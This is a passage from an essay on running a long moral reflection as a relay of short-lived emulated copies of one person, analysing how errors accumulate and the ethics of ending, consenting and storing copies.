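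(1 − 0.00001)^521,800 ≈ 0.5%.

Now suppose three copies work on every episode and make their mistakes independently. Their successors read all three sets of notes and keep whatever appears in at least two. A handoff then loses the point only if two or more copies drop it in the same week, which has a probability of about three in ten billion. The point survives the whole relay about 99.98% of the time.

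A loss rate of one in 100,000 is probably far too optimistic for people condensing each other's books. At one in a thousand, the point would have almost no chance of surviving a single relay and about a 21% chance with three copies. Five copies would bring the chance back to 99.5%. If the note-takers' mistakes were independent, designers could make up for carelessness by running a few more copies.

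But copies of one person don't make independent mistakes. Given the same input, they will drop the same point in the same week. Small random changes to the input would make the copies diverge, but would not change what this person tends to find boring, obvious or embarrassing. The next table keeps the original rate of one in 100,000 and assumes that some share of the losses occurs in all three copies at once.

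| Share of losses that hit all three copies | Chance that the point survives |
|---|---|
| None | 99.98% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 10% | 59% |
| Half | 7% |
| All | 0.5% |

Voting still helps a lot when a tenth of the losses have a common cause, but most of the benefit disappears when half of them do. With copies of one person, that share could easily be more than half.

Christiano draws a similar distinction between bad luck and what he calls attacks. He imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A large group of copies could cope, since two of them would rarely have the urge on the same day. But if a clever argument persuades one copy to sabotage the project, it would persuade all ten copies in a group that saw it. A vote would then make matters worse, because the unanimous result would look very reliable.

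Voting also takes time. Three copies who think about ethics for a week will write three different sets of notes, perhaps all of them good, and somebody has to decide which passages make the same point. If one set takes 7 hours to read and each copy still spends 3.5 hours writing, reading three sets reduces the share of the week left for new thinking from 85% to 65%.

### Going back to the originals

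Occasional repair seems a better defense against lost points. In the calculation, losses were permanent, but if the operator keeps every copy's original papers, a later copy can recover a lost point. Suppose copies check the notes against those papers every thousand weeks and restore anything important that is missing. Even with no voting and a loss rate of one in 100,000, the point would be in the notes at least 99% of the time. If each audit took ten weeks, auditing would take up about 1% of the reflection.

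A real audit would miss things, and an auditor with the same blind spots might agree that a point was not worth keeping. In the meantime, up to nineteen years of work could rest on notes that lacked it. Christiano's test for any procedure of this kind is whether correcting errors introduces more errors than it removes. He was optimistic that people could pass this test by working slowly and checking their reasoning in great detail, which is easier with half a million weeks available.

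The original papers are much less useful against a persuasive mistake, because they include the argument that persuaded everyone. Copies who never see the old conclusions could reveal a bias that built up through the notes, but not an error the person would make every time. They would also raise false alarms, since a copy working alone for a week will often fail to reach a correct conclusion that took its predecessors fifty years.

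A commenter on Armstrong's essay suggested a way to judge whole reflections instead of single conclusions. The designers would run copies from slightly different starting conditions for different lengths of time, from a week to ten thousand years. Before reading any answers, they would learn only how closely the answers agreed. This order is sensible because someone who has already read an eloquent answer is a poor judge of whether to trust it.

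If the one-year and hundred-year reflections agreed but the ten-thousand-year one reached a very different conclusion, the designers should worry about drift and also consider that the copies in the longest reflection might have discovered something. Close agreement across all three could just mean that the copies shared a prejudice, which slightly different starting conditions would not remove.

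### Making messages too simple to be dangerous

Designers could also limit what any copy reads, in the hope that short, simple messages don't have room for a harmful argument. Christiano defines the complexity of a message Q as

k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

where µ(Q) is roughly the chance that a person who picked a message at random, with no bad intentions, would pick Q. A strange or highly specific message has a low probability and therefore a high complexity. If the simplest message that could corrupt a careful reader is more complex than the pieces the group needs to work with, then the group can break every large message into pieces that are all safe.

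Breaking up a message helps partly because it hides what each piece is for. A copy asked for the date of an event can't tell whether the answer will be used in an argument about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. Someone who wanted to manipulate that copy would have very few ways to do it.

Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that none of a hundred million random messages would be an attack on a careful person, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10^30 messages. Those numbers correspond to about 27 and 100 bits of complexity. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, so 27 bits is a phrase of about five words and 100 bits is a sentence of about twenty. Twenty-word sentences aren't necessarily dangerous, but it would be very hard to show by random testing that none of them are, and a week's notes are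 as long as a book.

People who see only part of a problem lose any ability that depends on seeing the whole. Christiano uses an example from Wei Dai, in which a group has to translate a French sentence although no translator may look at all of it. The translation gets worse, and after enough splitting the group may not know French at all and can only recommend consulting a dictionary. Christiano would accept this if the group could still reason well enough to relearn what it needed from outside sources. Wei Dai doubted that it could, because he thought people would also lose their sense of what others mean and become far too literal. This seems a very serious loss for moral questions, because someone who may read only one sentence of a letter, though hard to manipulate, is unlikely to understand why its writer is upset.

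### Drift or learning

All these defenses hold the relay close to the original person, which is an advantage only if the original person was right. They limit learning as well as drift. In the model with 90% deference, copies could never get more than ten units away from their starting point, even if the weekly push came from good arguments instead of a bias.

The reflection is meant to change some of the person's views. One commenter on Armstrong's essay worried less about value drift in someone who spends ten thousand years on a single problem than in someone who simply lives that long. They made an exception for metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true, where they would probably want some drift. Another was more afraid that values would become rigid in the wrong position, as happens to people who form their opinions in youth and stop responding to the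 world. Fresh copies don't become rigid with age, but all half a million start with the opinions the person held at the time of the snapshot, including any unexamined prejudice.

Value drift is a change in values that the person would not have endorsed beforehand. In ordinary life nobody can test for this properly, because the earlier self is no longer around to ask. The operator of a relay can wake the earlier self, but the answer will depend on how the operator puts the question. Suppose the copies have concluded, after eight centuries, that parents owe their own children no more than they owe strangers. A fresh copy that hears only the conclusion will probably be appalled. It may agree after two months with the arguments, but it might also agree after two months with skillful propaganda.

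It would be fairer to consider how the person's views changed as well as what they became. Before the operator saves the snapshot, the person could write down which causes of change they would accept. They might accept changes that came from new facts, from noticing a contradiction, or from listening to the people affected, and reject any that came from exhaustion or from hearing only one side. A fresh copy could then trace how the notes on parents and children developed and judge whether earlier copies had good reasons for each change.

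Christiano proposed a similar standard for arguments. An argument is unreasonably persuasive if someone who fully understood how it had persuaded them would not think it should have. In principle, a bad argument could pass this test, however many times the test was repeated, by also persuading people that they were right to find it persuasive. Christiano found it hard to think of a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that such an argument should count as a mistake.

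Designers face the choice between drift and learning when they want to replace the starting snapshot with a saved expert. The expert keeps understanding that notes can't convey, but also keeps any drift. A cautious rule would require an earlier version of the person to interview each new expert and approve the change. If each expert interviews its own successor and approves one who has kept 99% of its values, only about 37% of the original values would remain after a hundred approvals, although nobody had approved more than a small change. If the original person conducts every interview, changes can't accumulate this way, but a wise expert may eventually seem too strange for that person to approve.

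## What ending an episode does to the copy

A relay keeps its thinkers close to the original person by ending each copy before it can change much. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagined groups of emulations with the same safeguard, who share one person's values and preserve them by agreeing to be deleted after a limited time. But if deletion seriously harms a copy, a ten-thousand-year relay of one-week episodes would spare one person a terrible ordeal by creating 521,800 people and inflicting that harm on each of them.

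This matters only if the copies are conscious, or at least have interests of their own. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) separates the question of whether an upload would be conscious from whether it would be the same person. Bostrom and Shulman think that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. If they are right, the remaining dispute is over how much a copy loses when its run stops.

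### Ending as forgetting

Hanson's spurs, the temporary copies in his emulation economy, are short-lived partly because people get tired. He estimates that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% per minute, so a worker is roughly 6% worse after an hour. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) of his book describes a hospital that saves a copy of an emulated surgeon after a single good night's sleep. Whenever the working surgeon gets tired, the hospital deletes that copy after the current operation and starts the rested one again.

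Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, expected some people to regard such an ending as death and others as not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party. He predicted that the relaxed attitude would spread, because people who held it would accept more opportunities to make copies. In *The Age of Em*, he similarly describes emulations who see a spur's end as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember. These are forecasts about which attitude will be common, and competition would favor the relaxed one even if it were mistaken.

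Hanson later argued that ending a spur is like forgetting a party, an argument the blog Nintil reconstructs and rejects. In one case, a person goes to a party and forgets it. In another, an emulation makes a spur, a copy that works and then ends while the original carries on. Hanson connects them with a third case, in which the operator archives the original, runs the spur, ends it and wakes the original. Only one of the two is active at a time, and the original wakes with no memory of what the spur did, just as the person has no memory of the party. Nintil replies that the party involves one continuous life with a gap in its memory, while the archive case involves two lives, one of which stops.

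A relay is much like the archive case, because the snapshot stays in storage while each copy works. But Hanson's original eventually wakes up and goes on living. In a relay, the next copy to wake also ends a week later, and after the final episode there may be nobody left to have forgotten anything. The biological person may be gone too, since Hanson expects the first brain scans to destroy the brain. Designers who rely on the forgetting view should therefore promise to start the snapshot once more after the reflection ends and let that copy live.

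### Loss by degrees

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions and character traits. This connection comes in degrees, and one person can have it with several successors. Parfit discussed sleeping pills that leave people awake for a while but prevent them from remembering that time. Someone who has taken such a pill is in much the same position as a copy near the end of its episode. The person who wakes up tomorrow will share their whole life except the last half hour, and hardly anyone would call losing that half hour dying.

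In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that people would survive teleportation, in which a machine destroys the body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought they would die. Shulman points out that this question is about descendants, since the rebuilt person comes from the original. A copy ending its week and the fresh copy that replaces it are more like siblings, because both come from the snapshot and neither comes from the other. Some people who would use the teleporter might therefore reasonably refuse to be the copy whose week ends.

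In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), the philosopher Jeff McMahan measures the loss another way. He considers how good the victim's future would have been, then discounts it if the victim has only weak psychological ties to their future self. He calls the result a time-relative interest in living. The discount helps explain why many people think a newborn loses less by dying than a twenty-year-old, even though the newborn loses more years.

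A ten-minute-old copy has more to lose than a newborn, because it has an adult's memories and plans, so its ties to its own possible future are as strong as anyone's. If the copy's own future is all that counts, ending it after ten minutes is about as bad as ending it after a year. The loss is small only if the life of a restarted snapshot counts as a continuation of the copy's own life. McMahan would probably deny that it does, since he thinks a person survives only if enough of the same brain goes on supporting consciousness.

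*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) applies Parfit's view to copies of AI systems. Copies with the same commitments have the same interests, so deleting one need not frustrate those interests if another carries on. The potential harm grows as the copies become less alike. On this account, it depends more on what a copy did during its week than on how long it ran. A copy that spent the week checking references has changed very little, but one that spent it imagining the care of a dying father may have come to care about things no other copy does.

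### The death of someone new

Bradley and Saad judge deletion more harshly. They argue that the company developing Emma creates and destroys many distinct people, and that destroying a person is normally a serious wrong. They also argue that self-defense doesn't excuse it, because even a coherent and competent Emma poses no immediate threat. A copy whose values have drifted slightly seems to pose no immediate threat either, and an operator worried about its influence can stop giving it work.

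The philosopher Thomas Nagel held that death is bad because of the good things it prevents. If he was right, Emma's death might be much worse for her than a typical human's death, or even a death at forty, because a digital person could live indefinitely. This would be true almost regardless of how long her episode lasted.

Bradley and Saad allow that people might survive having their memories erased, which makes the relay harder to judge. Suppose the operator deletes a copy and loads the snapshot onto the same computer, or instead leaves the copy in place and undoes every change the week made to its brain. Both procedures leave exactly the same data on the same machine, so it would be odd if the copy survived only one of them. People could conclude either that deletion followed by a restart is only forgetting, or that an erasure this thorough is death.

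### Half a million endings

The comparison below, made for this report, assumes that the person was forty when the operator saved the snapshot. The middle rows measure the loss by how much experience each copy has that no later copy shares, as a fraction of those forty years.

| | Ten-minute episodes | One-week episodes | One-year episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endings in 10,000 years | 526 million | 521,800 | 10,000 |
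| If ending is forgetting | Ten minutes of amnesia each | A week of amnesia each | A year of amnesia each |
| If loss comes in degrees, per ending | 0.00005% of a life | 0.05% of a life | 2.5% of a life |
| If loss comes in degrees, in total | 250 lives | 250 lives | 250 lives |
| If ending is death | 526 million deaths | 521,800 deaths | 10,000 deaths |

People who agree that endings are bad could still disagree about whether episodes should be longer or shorter. Anyone who thinks each ending is a death has a strong reason to prefer longer episodes, because fewer copies would end. If the loss is proportional to the time a copy has run, episode length makes no difference, since every version of the relay produces ten thousand years of experience that nobody goes on to remember. But people probably don't become distinctive at a steady rate. After ten minutes a copy is barely different from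 the snapshot, while after a year it may have new convictions, a half-finished book and perhaps a close friend in the simulation. If ending a copy after a year loses more than 52 times as much as ending one after a week, week-long episodes do less harm overall.

They might also disagree about how to add up the endings. *Eigenism* (2026) asks whether an AI that makes a thousand temporary copies and shuts down 999 has killed 999 workers or done something more like closing redundant browser tabs. It suggests that concern for a copy, like identity, should come in degrees. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* holds that the interests at stake do not grow in proportion to the number of nearly identical copies. On this view, if all half a million copies in a relay want the same person's marriage to go well, that counts as one interest.

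Even designers who are sure that ending a copy is only forgetting have to care about how its last day feels, because the copy's experiences are much harder to discount than the ending itself. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. On that view, if every copy spends its last hour in dread, the relay contains almost sixty years of dread, even though the copies are all alike. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* accepts that theories based on sentience may count each run separately.

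Some people think killing someone is less serious if they have been copied. Exolymph (2016) quotes a writer who sees murder as destroying something irreplaceable and concludes that deleting five of ten copies of an AI would be "at most like assault". Exolymph objects that if someone made ten copies of a human brain, each would be self-aware, and killing five would plainly be wrong. The objection seems right for copies who have been living separate lives, but less clearly right for copies who have been apart for only ten minutes, which is why the graded view is attractive.

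### Whether a reset is an endurance edit

A relay is meant to leave the person unedited, but a critic could object that ending an episode is itself an edit. Like an endurance edit, a reset turns a bored brain into one willing to keep working, in this case by erasing the memory of the tedium. A reset might even change more of the brain than an endurance edit does, since it undoes everything the person has learned since waking up.

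An example from Hanson's scenario shows the similarity clearly. As Slate Star Codex describes it, an employer could give an emulation one vacation, save it afterward, and start every working copy from that saved state. The employer would then have workers who always felt recently rested, without having changed anyone's need for rest.

Supporters of the relay can reply that a reset leaves the person's drives unchanged. A copy can still get bored, drop a pointless line of thought, miss its friends and complain about the schedule. Its feelings still inform its judgment, and nobody has made it content with conditions it would normally hate. This is a real difference from editing, and it matters most for the worry that weakening boredom or grief would distort the verdict.

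The reply doesn't cover feelings that take longer than an episode to develop. Suppose forty copies in a row work on the same argument about promises to the dead. Each finds it fresh, and none feels the weariness that would make a single person ask, after nine months, whether the argument was going anywhere. The notes can record that this is the fortieth week, but a copy can read that without being sick of the subject. A person who had spent four hundred years on ethics might also decide that the whole project was a mistake, but no copy will ever decide that from long experience, because none spends more than a week on it.

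Designers of a long reflection would also have to choose which snapshot to copy. Shulman suggests saving an emulation's state regularly and starting copies from the moment of peak productivity. The designers could similarly save a hundred snapshots on different days and choose the one whose copies worked hardest and complained least. The person's mood when that snapshot was taken would influence every episode. If the person was unusually free of loneliness that day, the designers would get much of the effect of a mild edit without changing any neurons. But they could choose only among states the person had actually reached, so they couldn't produce someone who would be content after three thousand years alone.

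The choice of whom to copy has larger effects. In a critique of *The Age of Em*, Econlib (2016) suggests that most emulations would be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". The relay needs someone willing to end half a million times. Such people might include Buddhists who doubt there is a lasting self, soldiers with a strong sense of duty, and people who don't much enjoy being alive. They may all be wise, but they have unusual views about death, sacrifice and personal identity, which are among the questions the reflection is supposed to answer.

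### Expectation and consent

Holden Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* describes someone who orders a temporary copy to help with a deadline after only half listening to the company's explanation. The copy wakes up in a hotel room and finds its original on a video call. "I didn't want to BE the copy!" it protests. The original offers it an evening at their favorite restaurant and argues that the end will be like falling asleep, since somebody with the same memories will wake up tomorrow. The copy asks what happens if it refuses to work, and learns that it will still end that night but won't get the dinner.

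Both the original and the copy signed up, in the sense that both remember doing so. The person's mistake was to picture themselves only as the one who stays. Before saving the snapshot, a volunteer for a relay should be able to say honestly that they expect to wake up as a copy with a week to live, and that they accept it. They could practice by living through a week in the simulated rooms, but the practice couldn't include the ending, which is what they most need to understand.

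In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that emulations can agree to the terms of their lives before anyone creates them, which is a better kind of consent than any human child gives. But a copy is a new run that loses its own week when the episode ends, and the original gives up nothing by agreeing on its behalf. Parents likewise can't consent to their children's deaths by setting the terms before conception. Agreement in advance counts for much less if the copy can't change its mind.

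Letting copies refuse would also create problems. If one copy in a hundred decided at the end of its week that it wanted to live, a relay of 520,000 weekly episodes would produce about 5,200 objectors. An operator could end them anyway, change a random number in the briefing and rerun each of those weeks until a copy cooperated. Nobody in the simulation would know about the earlier protests. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that digital people might need a right to leave certain conditions permanently, including a ban on reloading copies that objected to being reloaded. All copies in a relay come from one snapshot, so a strict version of that ban would let a single objector stop the whole reflection. A weaker rule could require the operator to let the objector live, put its reasons in the notes and ask the next copy whether to continue.

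Even if all the copies consented, their consent would not settle every ethical question. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent is not a reliable safeguard when someone has engineered it, or when one unusually compliant person can be copied to form an enormous underclass. They also think we should avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of being created.

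The copies would probably consider whether ending them is wrong, since a reflection on values would naturally cover the ethics of copying people. A copy with two days left has a personal stake in the answer and may find it hard to think about anything else. Hiding the schedule would deceive the copies, and they would soon discover it from earlier copies' notes. The designers should decide in advance what happens if the copies conclude in year forty that the relay is wrong. If it continues, copies will keep being ended despite their own best judgment that this is wrong.

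### Storing copies instead of deleting them

At the end of each episode, the operator could save the copy instead of deleting it. Bostrom and Shulman recommend something similar for today's most advanced AI systems, so that people could later revive them and give them better lives. They suggest that a storage budget of around 0.1% of a system's running costs may be reasonable. Ideally the operator would keep the copy's full final state, or failing that, enough information to reconstruct it exactly.

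Hanson's 1994 essay assumed that a brain model might need 10^15 bits of memory. At that size, storing the final state of every copy in a weekly relay would take about 65 million terabytes. If the emulation is deterministic, the operator could store far less and reconstruct any copy from the starting snapshot, the notes each copy read and any random numbers. But reconstructing a copy would mean running its week again from the beginning, so somebody would have to live through any misery in that week a second time.

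Storing a copy when its episode ends only pauses it, and a pause may do no harm by itself. Bostrom and Shulman compare starting an emulation to waking up after a coma. But a copy that is never restarted misses as much life as a deleted one, so the value of storage depends on whether somebody will pay to restart the copies. A world that has finished a long reflection might be rich enough to do so. It would then contain half a million people who remember the same childhood and may all want to return to the same spouse.

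Karnofsky's reluctant copy is also offered retirement, in which it would live on very slowly in a community of other retired copies. At a thousandth of human speed, all 521,800 copies together would cost as much to run as 522 emulations at normal speed, but each would experience less than nine hours per calendar year. Hanson expects a subjective year to cost about the same at any speed. If so, giving every copy fifty subjective years of retirement would cost about 2,600 times as much as the reflection itself. With one-year episodes, there would be only 10,000 copies, and their retirement would cost fifty times as much as the reflection.

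### Answers that nobody lives through

All of this applies only to copies that someone runs. In Christiano's 2012 proposal and in Leake's, the AI might only estimate the outcome of the reflection. In that case no copy is run, so there is no one to harm, however many episodes the mathematical definition includes.

If the AI predicts what a copy would write by simulating its brain for a week, it has run the copy, and calling the computation a prediction doesn't make it harmless. Bostrom and Shulman discuss the related case of digital actors who play suffering characters. They think this is acceptable if the actor is well off, but not if the actor's preparation creates an internal model of the character that really suffers. If systems can imitate suffering without any consciousness or capacity for welfare, those would also be acceptable.

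The moral question about ending copies disappears when nothing in the computation has experiences or interests of its own. A stored answer meets this condition because reading it doesn't run the copy again. A rough statistical guess almost certainly meets it too. Detailed models that predict a person's reasoning step by step are less clear, since nobody knows how detailed such a model can get before it has experiences or interests of its own. But a long reflection is most useful where rough guesses fail, on questions where a week of careful thought would change the person's mind. Predicting the answers to those questions accurately is also most likely to require something close to the person.

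Designers could reduce the number of endings without eliminating them. The AI might run a hundred episodes in full, use them to learn how this person's views tend to develop, and estimate the rest. A hundred people would still have a week to live, but that is few enough to store them all and run them again in retirement. Fifty years of retirement for each would take half as much computation as a ten-thousand-year relay.
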